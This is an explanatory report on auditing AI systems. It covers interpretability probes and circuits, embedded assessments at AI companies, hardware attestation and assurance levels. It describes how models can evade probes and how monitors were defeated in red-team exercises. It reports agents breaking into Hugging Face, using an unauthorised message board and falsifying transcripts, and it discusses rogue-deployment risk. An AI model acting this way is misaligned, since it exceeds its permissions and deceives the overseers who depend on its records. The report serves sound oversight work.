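A probe is a simple classifier that an auditor trains on a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the loan agent's model distinguishes invented applications from real ones. The auditor runs the model on 100 of each and records the activations, which in this simplified example are two numbers per application. Training produces a formula, say twice the first number minus the second. A real application with activations of 0.3 and 0.9 scores −0.3, and an invented one with 1.1 and 0.4 scores 1.8. The auditor treats any score above zero as "invented" and tests the formula on new applications.

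If the probe sorts these correctly, the auditor can claim that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it. The probe also may not have found what the auditor was looking for. If the invented applicants all have round incomes, it may only detect round numbers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends following a probe with an experiment. For example, the auditor could shift the activations in the direction the probe found and see whether the loan decisions change.

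Probes can be very accurate in tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study of probes that separated honest answers from strategically deceptive ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. The AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. But at that rate, a company whose agents take 10 million actions a day would get about 100,000 false alarms daily.

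AI companies mostly use probes as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with probes, followed by AI and human reviewers. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task (*Models know when they’re reward hacking*, 2026).

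A model can also learn to evade a probe. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an experiment that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although the researchers needed access to the probe or control over the model's training. An AI company controls its models' training, so an auditor should build the probe after training ends and keep it secret.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the auditor trained it to find, while a sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Models can represent more concepts than they have numbers in their activations, so a single number may respond to several unrelated concepts. The autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these concepts. It learns a large dictionary of "features" and rebuilds each activation from as few of them as possible.

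In the two-number example, a dictionary might have three features: "foreign currency" (1, 0), "late payment" (0, 1) and "income from several countries" (0.6, 0.8). The model reads an application and produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could rebuild this from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, but 2 of the third is better because it gives the same numbers with a single feature. Researchers or another AI model read the texts that activate each feature most strongly, then name the feature.

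An auditor could use this to support a claim such as "a feature that usually responds to foreign income was active when the agent refused this application". A claim that the model took no account of foreign income is much harder to support. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may fail to respond to some examples of its concept, so an inactive feature doesn't prove that the concept was absent. The name given to the feature may also be wrong.

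Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than probes on practical tasks. An auditor may not always need a sparse autoencoder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether a model's individual neurons, the units that make up its layers, could detect harmful text without extra training. In open models, the neurons they selected generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

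### Circuits

Circuit discovery is the search for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, tends to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers often use activation patching to find the parts responsible.

Let *F* be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose *F* is 4 on the original sentence. If the researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", the right answer becomes "John" and *F* falls to −4. The researcher then runs the altered sentence again, but gives one component the activation it had in the original run. If *F* rises to −1, the component's effect is

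Δ = *F*(patched) − *F*(altered) = −1 − (−4) = 3

out of the 8 points that separate the two runs. The researcher repeats this for other components, and those with large effects form a candidate circuit. Removing each one in turn shows whether the circuit needs it.

In an audit of the loan agent, a circuit could support a claim such as "these components produce the refusal when the stated income doesn't match the bank's records". This is closer to an explanation than what a probe or a feature provides, because the researcher has changed the components and observed the effect. But the claim holds only for the kinds of application tested. Lan and colleagues also point out that the choice of score can change which components appear important.

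### Whether two analysts would find the same circuit

Annex IV of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". A provider might offer a circuit as evidence, though the Act doesn't require one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Ajay Mahale tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

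Mahale used GPT-2 small and the task with Mary and John, and varied seven choices that an analyst has to make:

- how to score the connections between components
- what to substitute for the activations of a part that the analyst removes
- how to alter the sentences
- how to measure whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the wording of the prompts
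- the random seed, which here decides which prompts the analyst samples

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or "specifications". No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file. It stated whether the behaviour arose mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it involved few or many components. If *N* specifications give a claim, and *n*꜀ of them give statement *c*, the chance that two specifications give different statements is

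*D* = 1 − Σ *n*꜀(*n*꜀ − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1)

For example, if six of ten analyses point to the early layers and four to the late layers, *D* is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or about 53%.

In the experiment, *D* was 73.2%. The most common statement, which attributed the behaviour to many components concentrated in the early layers, had a share of only 41.1%. The second most common, at 28.5%, attributed it to a few components in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other, but a company could reach either by a defensible method and file the one it preferred.

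Agreeing on some of the choices in advance would help, but not enough:

| What the analysts agree on in advance | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None of the seven choices | 73.2% |
| The random seed | 73.1% |
| What to substitute for removed parts | 70.1% |
| How to measure success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also left out of the statement | 27.1% |

The analysts described different mechanisms, not the same one in different words. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most about 4% of their connections. When Mahale ran the circuits on individual sentences, they succeeded and failed on the same sentences barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

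However, the circuits were not arbitrary. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for circuits that Mahale drew at random. Across all sizes, the random circuits look more consistent, but only because very large ones touch every component and so always produce the same statement.

The study covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on another small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so by August, and writes that larger models could be either more or less consistent. The statements about layers would also mean little to someone refused a loan. Mahale therefore tried statements about which part of the input mattered most, and even the simplest version, with only two possible answers, differed in 39.5% of pairs. The results are good evidence that a regulator shouldn't accept a single circuit analysis on trust,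 but the percentages may not apply to a model a bank would use.

### A rule for filing explanations

Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement based on a circuit only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of the commonest statement and α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. At a tolerance of 5%, at least 95% of the analyses would have to give the same statement. The study's 41.1% fails even at a tolerance of 20%.

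The company would list every analysis setting a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each, and publish the program that turns circuits into statements. It would then run the analyses and report what share produced each statement and how many gave no result. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis was right.

The rule is simple and checkable, but a company could pass it too easily. The company draws up the list of settings, so it could include 50 nearly identical ones that give the statement it wants and two that don't, and pass with a share of 96%. A vague enough statement, such as "the decision depends on the application", would also pass every time.

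The share also excludes analyses that find no circuit. Including them would lower the share for the most common statement in Mahale's study from 41.1% to 19.6%. A standards body should therefore choose the settings and the level of detail, and limit how many analyses may fail. Even then, a high share shows only that the statement is stable, since every setting on the list could lead to the same mistake.

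### The case for demanding internal evidence anyway

Despite such results, there is a case against relying entirely on tests of behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu argue that those tests can't support some of the claims regulators care about most. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one, so a regulator with clean results can't tell which one was tested. Janssen's criterion for logs rests on the same reasoning.

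They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents. For each, they compared the access its evidence seems to require with the access outside evaluators normally get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". They judge that secure access arrangements could close this gap for the AI Act's rules on the riskiest general-purpose models. For California's SB 53, they judge that evaluators don't yet have what they would need.

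Article 14 of the AI Act, another of their examples, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but doesn't specify how faithful the interpretation must be. A picture highlighting the words that supposedly influenced the output might meet this requirement as written and still mislead a loan officer.

They consider tests of behaviour sufficient for measuring bias and robustness, or for showing that a model has a particular ability, but they think internal evidence is necessary for showing that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. By this standard, most of the rules discussed for the loan agent need only tests of behaviour.

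The paper's title overstates what the laws demand. A company can mostly comply with SB 53 and the AI Act by assessing and documenting its risks, without proving that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this can satisfy the letter of a law. They also checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text. But the problem they describe is real. SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them, and they can't report deception they can't detect.

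They don't think interpretability is ready to fill the gap by itself, so they propose a voluntary pilot. A company might claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Besides ordinary test results, it would supply three kinds of evidence:

- a probe that recognises the prompts the model should refuse
- a patching experiment that identifies the components on which the refusals depend
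- a comparison showing that this mechanism appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would reproduce each result on secure hardware that keeps the weights secret, within a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome whether or not it matched. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They don't expect full patching of models with more than 405 billion, or the comparison with the model before safety training, to be practical on such hardware yet.

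Requiring three kinds of evidence makes it harder for a company to pass by manipulating one of them. But the verifier would run the company's own code, and so could confirm a circuit without learning that another defensible method yields a different one. The pilot would be stronger if the verifier also varied the settings, as Mahale did.

An auditor can also largely test the example claim by sending the model dangerous requests. Hidden objectives are much harder to detect, because a probe trained on known kinds of deception may not detect a new one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying the absence of harmful mechanisms among the field's unsolved problems.

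### What an audit of internals would require

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets eight requirements for such an audit, which cover the process from defining a safety property to checking a repair. For the loan agent, lending experts might define the property, for example that the agent treats income from abroad no worse than the same income earned at home. Technical auditors would then find the relevant circuit and validate it, translate their findings into lending terms, and estimate how much of the agent's behaviour the explanation covers. If the company then corrected the model, they would check that the correction lasts and hasn't damaged anything else.

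The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically in large models, and they can't faithfully translate the results into an expert's terms with a measured level of coverage. The second failure matters a great deal to a supervisor, because an explanation that covers 70% of refusals might be useful, but only if the supervisor knows that the other 30% remain unexplained.

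In a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026, Lan and colleagues call for guidelines on auditing interpretability research itself. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. A regulator who had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt its conclusion.

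They want researchers to discuss replications and failed experiments on a shared platform, develop guidelines from what they learn, and track which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. Their paper offers early examples of checks, and an auditor could use several of them now:

| Common mistake | Check |
|---|---|
| An explanation fits only the cases the researchers studied | Test it on altered inputs and on data they set aside |
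| The researchers picked favourable examples | Use all the data or a random sample, and report failures |
| The method would find a pattern in anything | Run it on a random model and confirm that the result gets worse |
| The researchers found only a correlation | Change the component and see whether the behaviour changes |

Lan and colleagues caution that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system until researchers have tried and refined it. A regulator could still refuse to consider internal evidence that has not undergone these four checks, since they are a minimal standard.

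### What developers have found inside their models

AI developers have begun to report internal evidence in system cards, the documents they publish with new models about testing and risks. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the clearest figures, from the experiment on suppressing signs of test awareness. According to Henry, the model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit it, but its output expressed suspicion of a test in more than 80. When Anthropic's researchers steered its activations away from directions associated with that suspicion, it took the harmful action in 0–5% of cases under most settings, and in up to 8–9% under others. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

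Steering may change more than the model's awareness of tests, so the 8–9% failure rate under steering may not be the model's rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. At its worst, the steered model failed no more often than its predecessor, which had failed about 11% of the time.

In 2026 Anthropic used a new method, natural language autoencoders, in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description presumably contains much of the same information. The descriptions revealed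 cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it.

The training rewards accurate rebuilding, not truthful descriptions, so a description can be plausible but wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

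For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of this work, lists features with names such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Researchers used gradients to identify which features contributed to a behaviour. An investigator has to check what activated a feature with an alarming name, because one called "avoiding suspicion" might also respond when the model reads a crime novel.

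The need for such methods is growing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reads only what a model writes will therefore tend to miss more.

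But Anthropic's team no longer focuses on fully explaining how models work. Lindsey wrote that it had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A regulator who requires a complete explanation of a frontier model would be asking for something that two leading teams no longer treat as a near-term goal.

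According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese summary of Lindsey's post, Anthropic doesn't yet consider activation monitoring reliable enough to be the main defence, but finds it can catch problems that other monitoring misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques, not only those that use activations, as "poorly understood".

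Investigators can examine internals only if the company has kept the model and allows access to it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's investigators relied on transcripts. They found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Henry notes that METR couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A regulator could require companies to preserve any model involved in a serious incident until investigators have finished with it.

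### Using internals as leads

A lead only has to be right often enough to be worth checking. Suppose the loan agent wrongly takes nationality into account in 1% of its refusals. The AI company lets an auditor run a probe on the model, and the probe flags 200 refusals. The auditor reruns each application many times with a different nationality and finds that the outcome changes in 40 cases. Four out of five flags were wrong, but a random sample of 200 refusals would have contained only about two real cases. The bank can't dismiss the 40 cases by attacking the probe, because the reruns prove them independently.

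If the probe had flagged nothing, the auditor could not have treated that as evidence of compliance without knowing how often the probe misses real cases, including kinds absent from its training examples. For hidden objectives, researchers can estimate this miss rate only from models in which they planted the objective themselves, and an objective that arose naturally might look different.

Internal evidence is more useful for challenging a company's claim. Suppose an AI company says it has removed dangerous hacking knowledge from a model, and the model now does badly on a test of that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone this kind of "unlearning" and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who saw signs of hidden knowledge could fine-tune the model to see whether the knowledge came back.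 If it did, the auditor would have disproved the claim without relying on an interpretation of the neurons.

If a probe finds serious signs of misbehaviour in a model's activations, a regulator could require the company to investigate them, confirm or rule them out by a second method, and keep the results for the auditor. A flag from a probe shouldn't count as a breach by itself, because companies would then have a reason to stop using probes, or to keep training the model until the flags disappeared, which might only teach it to evade the probe.

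## Inspecting company systems and data centres

An auditor can check some rules only by inspecting the company. For example, a rule that makes an AI company investigate whatever its probes flag achieves nothing if the probes are switched off or nobody reads the flags. An auditor can't find that out from the model, even with full access to it, because it depends on the company's other software and on its staff. Inspection is also needed to check rules about the chips that models run on, such as a limit on the computing power a company may use for training.

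Banks are used to inspections. European Central Bank inspectors work from a lockable office in the bank and get read-only access to the relevant systems, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A supervisor on site could watch the loan agent's doubtful cases arrive in the loan officers' queue. The AI company that supplies the model has much less experience of inspections. Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models through a programming interface.

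### What evaluators examine inside an AI company

Embedded assessments give outside evaluators access similar to that of a company's own staff. A paper by Charnock and colleagues, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, focuses on the AI agents that companies use internally to write code, run experiments and train other models. These agents may have fewer restrictions than the versions customers get, and some can reach the company's most sensitive systems. The paper recommends that assessments cover at least monitoring, permissions and alignment.

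The evaluators check how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably the monitors recognise harmful actions, and whether alerts reach a reviewer in time. They should also check which activity is unmonitored, because a high coverage figure can be misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read its models' reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

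Inspectors check whether each agent's permissions limit it to the tools, data and computing power its task requires. They can also tell a capable model to try to leave its sandbox, then measure how long the company takes to notice. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this test.

The evaluators assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. They test versions of the model saved during training, because worrying behaviour can appear midway and be invisible in the finished model. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, for example, the share of outputs in which the model remarked on being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. Evaluators would also judge whether the company's methods are likely to work on the models it expects to have in three, six and twelve months. Such judgements are useful expert advice, but two auditors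 could easily disagree about them, so they would make a poor legal requirement.

Evaluators gather evidence from systems, staff and documents. Suppose a company's policy is that a person reviews every serious alert within an hour. An evaluator reads the policy, learns from an employee that one reviewer covers the whole night, and then plants a test alert at 3 a.m. that nobody opens until 9 a.m. The evaluator needs all three sources to find that the company isn't following its policy and to explain why. Staff may still behave differently when evaluators are present, or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

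Working on site can reduce the risk of leaks, because evaluators use the company's laptops and the company doesn't have to open sensitive systems to the internet. Attackers can also target evaluators. METR reports on its *Updates* page that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they got nothing sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously. They point to US nuclear plants, each of which has at least two resident inspectors. A short visit is cheaper and easier to plan, but the evaluators have to leave on the agreed day even if they have just found something.

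### Who hears about a serious finding

The paper recommends that evaluators report to a named senior employee who is formally accountable for the company's response, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. It also recommends that the evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and that the company publish which of their recommendations it will follow and why it rejects the others.

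The paper includes governments only as a later addition, for particularly serious cases that the company's own governance has failed to deal with. It doesn't specify which findings should trigger escalation, so a regulator could learn of a dangerous weakness months late, from a public report with the details removed. A law could instead require evaluators to notify the regulator of any serious weakness that the company hasn't fixed within, say, 30 days. Companies might then be less willing to invite evaluators in, but that matters only while assessments are voluntary.

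### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee acted as a misbehaving AI and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. Anthropic fixed one of them in less than 24 hours.

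METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the employee defeated some monitors with modest effort. It concludes that the models of the time would have found this very hard because the company could have read their planning. The exercise covered only some of the monitoring, and METR's public account doesn't mention any test of whether alerts reached the right people. METR and the research nonprofit Redwood Research later sent one person each to OpenAI for a similar three-week exercise, which also found new weaknesses.

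The work at Anthropic contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and see the model's unedited reasoning, and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it robust against a serious effort to shut it down.

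None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report. But each could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its information, so a reader can't tell whether another company took part and then withdrew. The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledges how much it depended on the companies' goodwill. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator would therefore learn little from the report about which of the four had the worst monitoring.

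### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They investigated what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, and why.

The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used without permission. At ten seconds per entry, reading the message board alone would take one person about 3,300 hours. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have a total of 180 hours. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 worth of model access.

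The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, so they had to rely on records that OpenAI gave them. The agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, which also lacked an estimated 10% of the agents' activity because some environments were reset and some runs ended early. Being on site helped a little, since the investigators could ask how OpenAI had compiled the data, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps.

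Outsiders may need the model, the environment it ran in and enough computing power to run it again to investigate an incident independently. A duty to preserve the model should therefore also cover both that environment and network records from equipment that the agents couldn't alter.

### Access and redaction in the late-2026 agreements

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's older terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. The terms have since improved.

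In a new approach to risk assessment published on 14 October 2026, METR asks for the right to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies be allowed to redact only material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, and that they not be allowed to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

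OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in a November post, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even with a limited right to redact, a company can remove most of the key evidence from a published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose these redactions, and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

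Despite the redactions, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check much of that judgement themselves.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is strong, because the risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't explain why a public body can't see it in private.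 A law on embedded assessments should give the regulator the full report, even if the company redacts the public version.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence and staff to be a meaningful check, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would have to step aside. AI companies have also given METR free access to models for its research.

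Bank examiners have legal authority to stay even if the bank dislikes their findings, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Staffing may improve, as METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public-interest body that would oversee AI auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as happens in US financial auditing. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, it is more practical to start by disclosing their ties to the companies they evaluate and having colleagues outside the company review the findings than by banning such ties.

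### How a chip can prove what software it loaded

Even inside a company, evaluators mostly see what its computers display. If a screen shows that version 4 of a model is running, they are trusting the software behind the screen. Attestation can check what is running by using a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a chip and that the chip's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

Suppose the bank's supervisor wants to know whether the model that the bank tested in spring is the one now handling loan applications in the AI company's data centre. During the spring tests, the supervisor kept a hash of the model's weights and of the software that runs it. The check then works as follows:

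1. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and stores the hashes where later software can't change them.
2. The approved software loads the model, hashes its weights and adds the result to the stored hashes.
3. The supervisor sends the server a new random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The supervisor uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip made the signature, then compares the hashes with those from spring.

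The random number prevents the company from replaying an answer it saved while the right model was running. If even one weight has changed, the hash will differ. The supervisor never sees the weights, so the check reveals no trade secrets. The check works only if the software in step 2 hashes the weights it actually uses, so an auditor has to review that software first.

Companies already use attestation, but to assure customers that the operator of a data centre can't read their data. Nvidia has offered it on AI chips since the H100. In a service Apple introduced in 2024, iPhones send some AI requests only to servers that attest to running software Apple has published for inspection. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires attestation.

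The change of purpose matters because a company under inspection has physical access to its own servers. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then pass off unprotected AI work as protected, even on Nvidia's chips. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against someone who can open the machine. A regulator relying on attestation would therefore also need physical measures, such as tamper-evident seals on the servers and surprise visits to check them.

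### What visits, power and network traffic reveal

Inspectors can count the chips at a site and compare their serial numbers with sales records. They can also look at the cabling, because training a large model usually requires fast connections between thousands of chips.

A power meter limits how much computing a site can have done. Suppose a data centre full of H100s, now an older chip, draws 14 megawatts. Each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so the site has about 10,000 chips running. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that:

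10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. This 14-megawatt site could reach that figure in 29 days, while a 1-megawatt site with the same chips would take more than a year. An inspector who knows which chips are installed can therefore use the electricity meter to almost rule out a large training run at a small site. If newer chips did three times as much work for the same power, the 14-megawatt site would reach the threshold in ten days.

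An inspector can't tell from the electricity meter what the computing was for. The pattern of power use gives a clue, since thousands of chips in a training run tend to calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. But *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains that these swings can strain the electricity grid and describes ways to smooth them out. A company that smooths its power use to protect the grid could also remove the inspector's clue.

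Inspectors can learn from the volume of network traffic even if the traffic is encrypted. A thousand-word answer is about 6 kilobytes of text. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is a terabyte, the size of about 170 million such answers. An unexplained outgoing terabyte might mean that someone is stealing the model, or that the company is moving it to a site it hasn't declared. A thief could send the model out slowly among ordinary answers, so an inspector would need a limit on total traffic as well as an alarm for sudden peaks.

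Inspectors could rerun some of the work to learn what the chips were computing. The company would declare its code, data and random numbers, a device on the network would record what the chips sent, and a separate computer that both sides trust would repeat a random sample of the work. Rounding makes exact matches unlikely, but *DiFR* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an approximate comparison can work for a model's answers. When the checker knew the random numbers, it could reliably tell a model from a cheaper, compressed version within 300 tokens. This could help a customer, such as a bank, check whether its supplier has secretly substituted a worse model.

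The most ambitious plans are for treaties between countries that don't trust each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They caution that most of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it.

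| Method | What it can establish | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software and weights a particular server loaded | In use to protect customers' data | The owner can tamper with the hardware |
| Site visit | How many chips are present and how they are connected | Routine in other industries | The company can change things afterwards |
| Power metering | The most computing a site can have done | Meters are common; using them to verify AI rules is a proposal | Doesn't reveal the purpose |
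| Network monitoring | Large transfers of data | Companies use it for security; sealed devices for inspectors are a proposal | Small transfers blend in |
| Rerunning a sample | Whether the declared work matches the work done | Research tests | Covers only work the company declared |

None of these methods helps at a site the inspectors don't know about. The largest data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and building permits, and estimates their power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. But a thousand H100 chips need only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. A company can also split a job across chips rented from several cloud providers, none of which sees the whole job.

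Running a finished model takes even less hardware than training one. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the trillion-weight model. Hardware inspection is therefore much better suited to rules on large training runs than to rules on how companies use their existing models.

### What the right hash leaves open

The supervisor doesn't know how the model will treat the next applicant, even if every site is declared, the seals are intact, and the chips prove that the approved model handled every application under the approved controls.

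The hash identifies the weights, but nobody can tell from the weights how the model will handle an application it has never seen. Attestation lets the supervisor apply the spring test results to the model now in use, which is valuable, but it doesn't strengthen those results. Failures too rare to appear in the spring tests can still happen. If the approved model had a hidden objective that the tests missed, attestation would only prove that the same model was running.

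Controls have the same limitation. A chip can prove that the monitoring software was loaded, but not that the software recognises every harmful action. The chip can also prove that the loan agent was connected to the officers' queue, but not that the officers read the files. Even if the hash covers the agent's standing instructions, it can't cover the applications and credit files in advance, because they are new each time.

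In principle, auditors can easily check compliance with a rule that allows only approved models under approved controls, and they would catch a company that tested one model and then sold a worse one. The rule's protection for applicants depends almost entirely on the quality of the approval process.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits that differ this much in depth shouldn't all have the same label. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Higher levels require more access to model internals, training processes, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff.

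| Level | Access and evidence the auditor needs | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Enough non-public information for a time-limited audit of particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
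| AAL-3 | Access across the company's systems and processes, so that the auditor takes few assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous access and evidence strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

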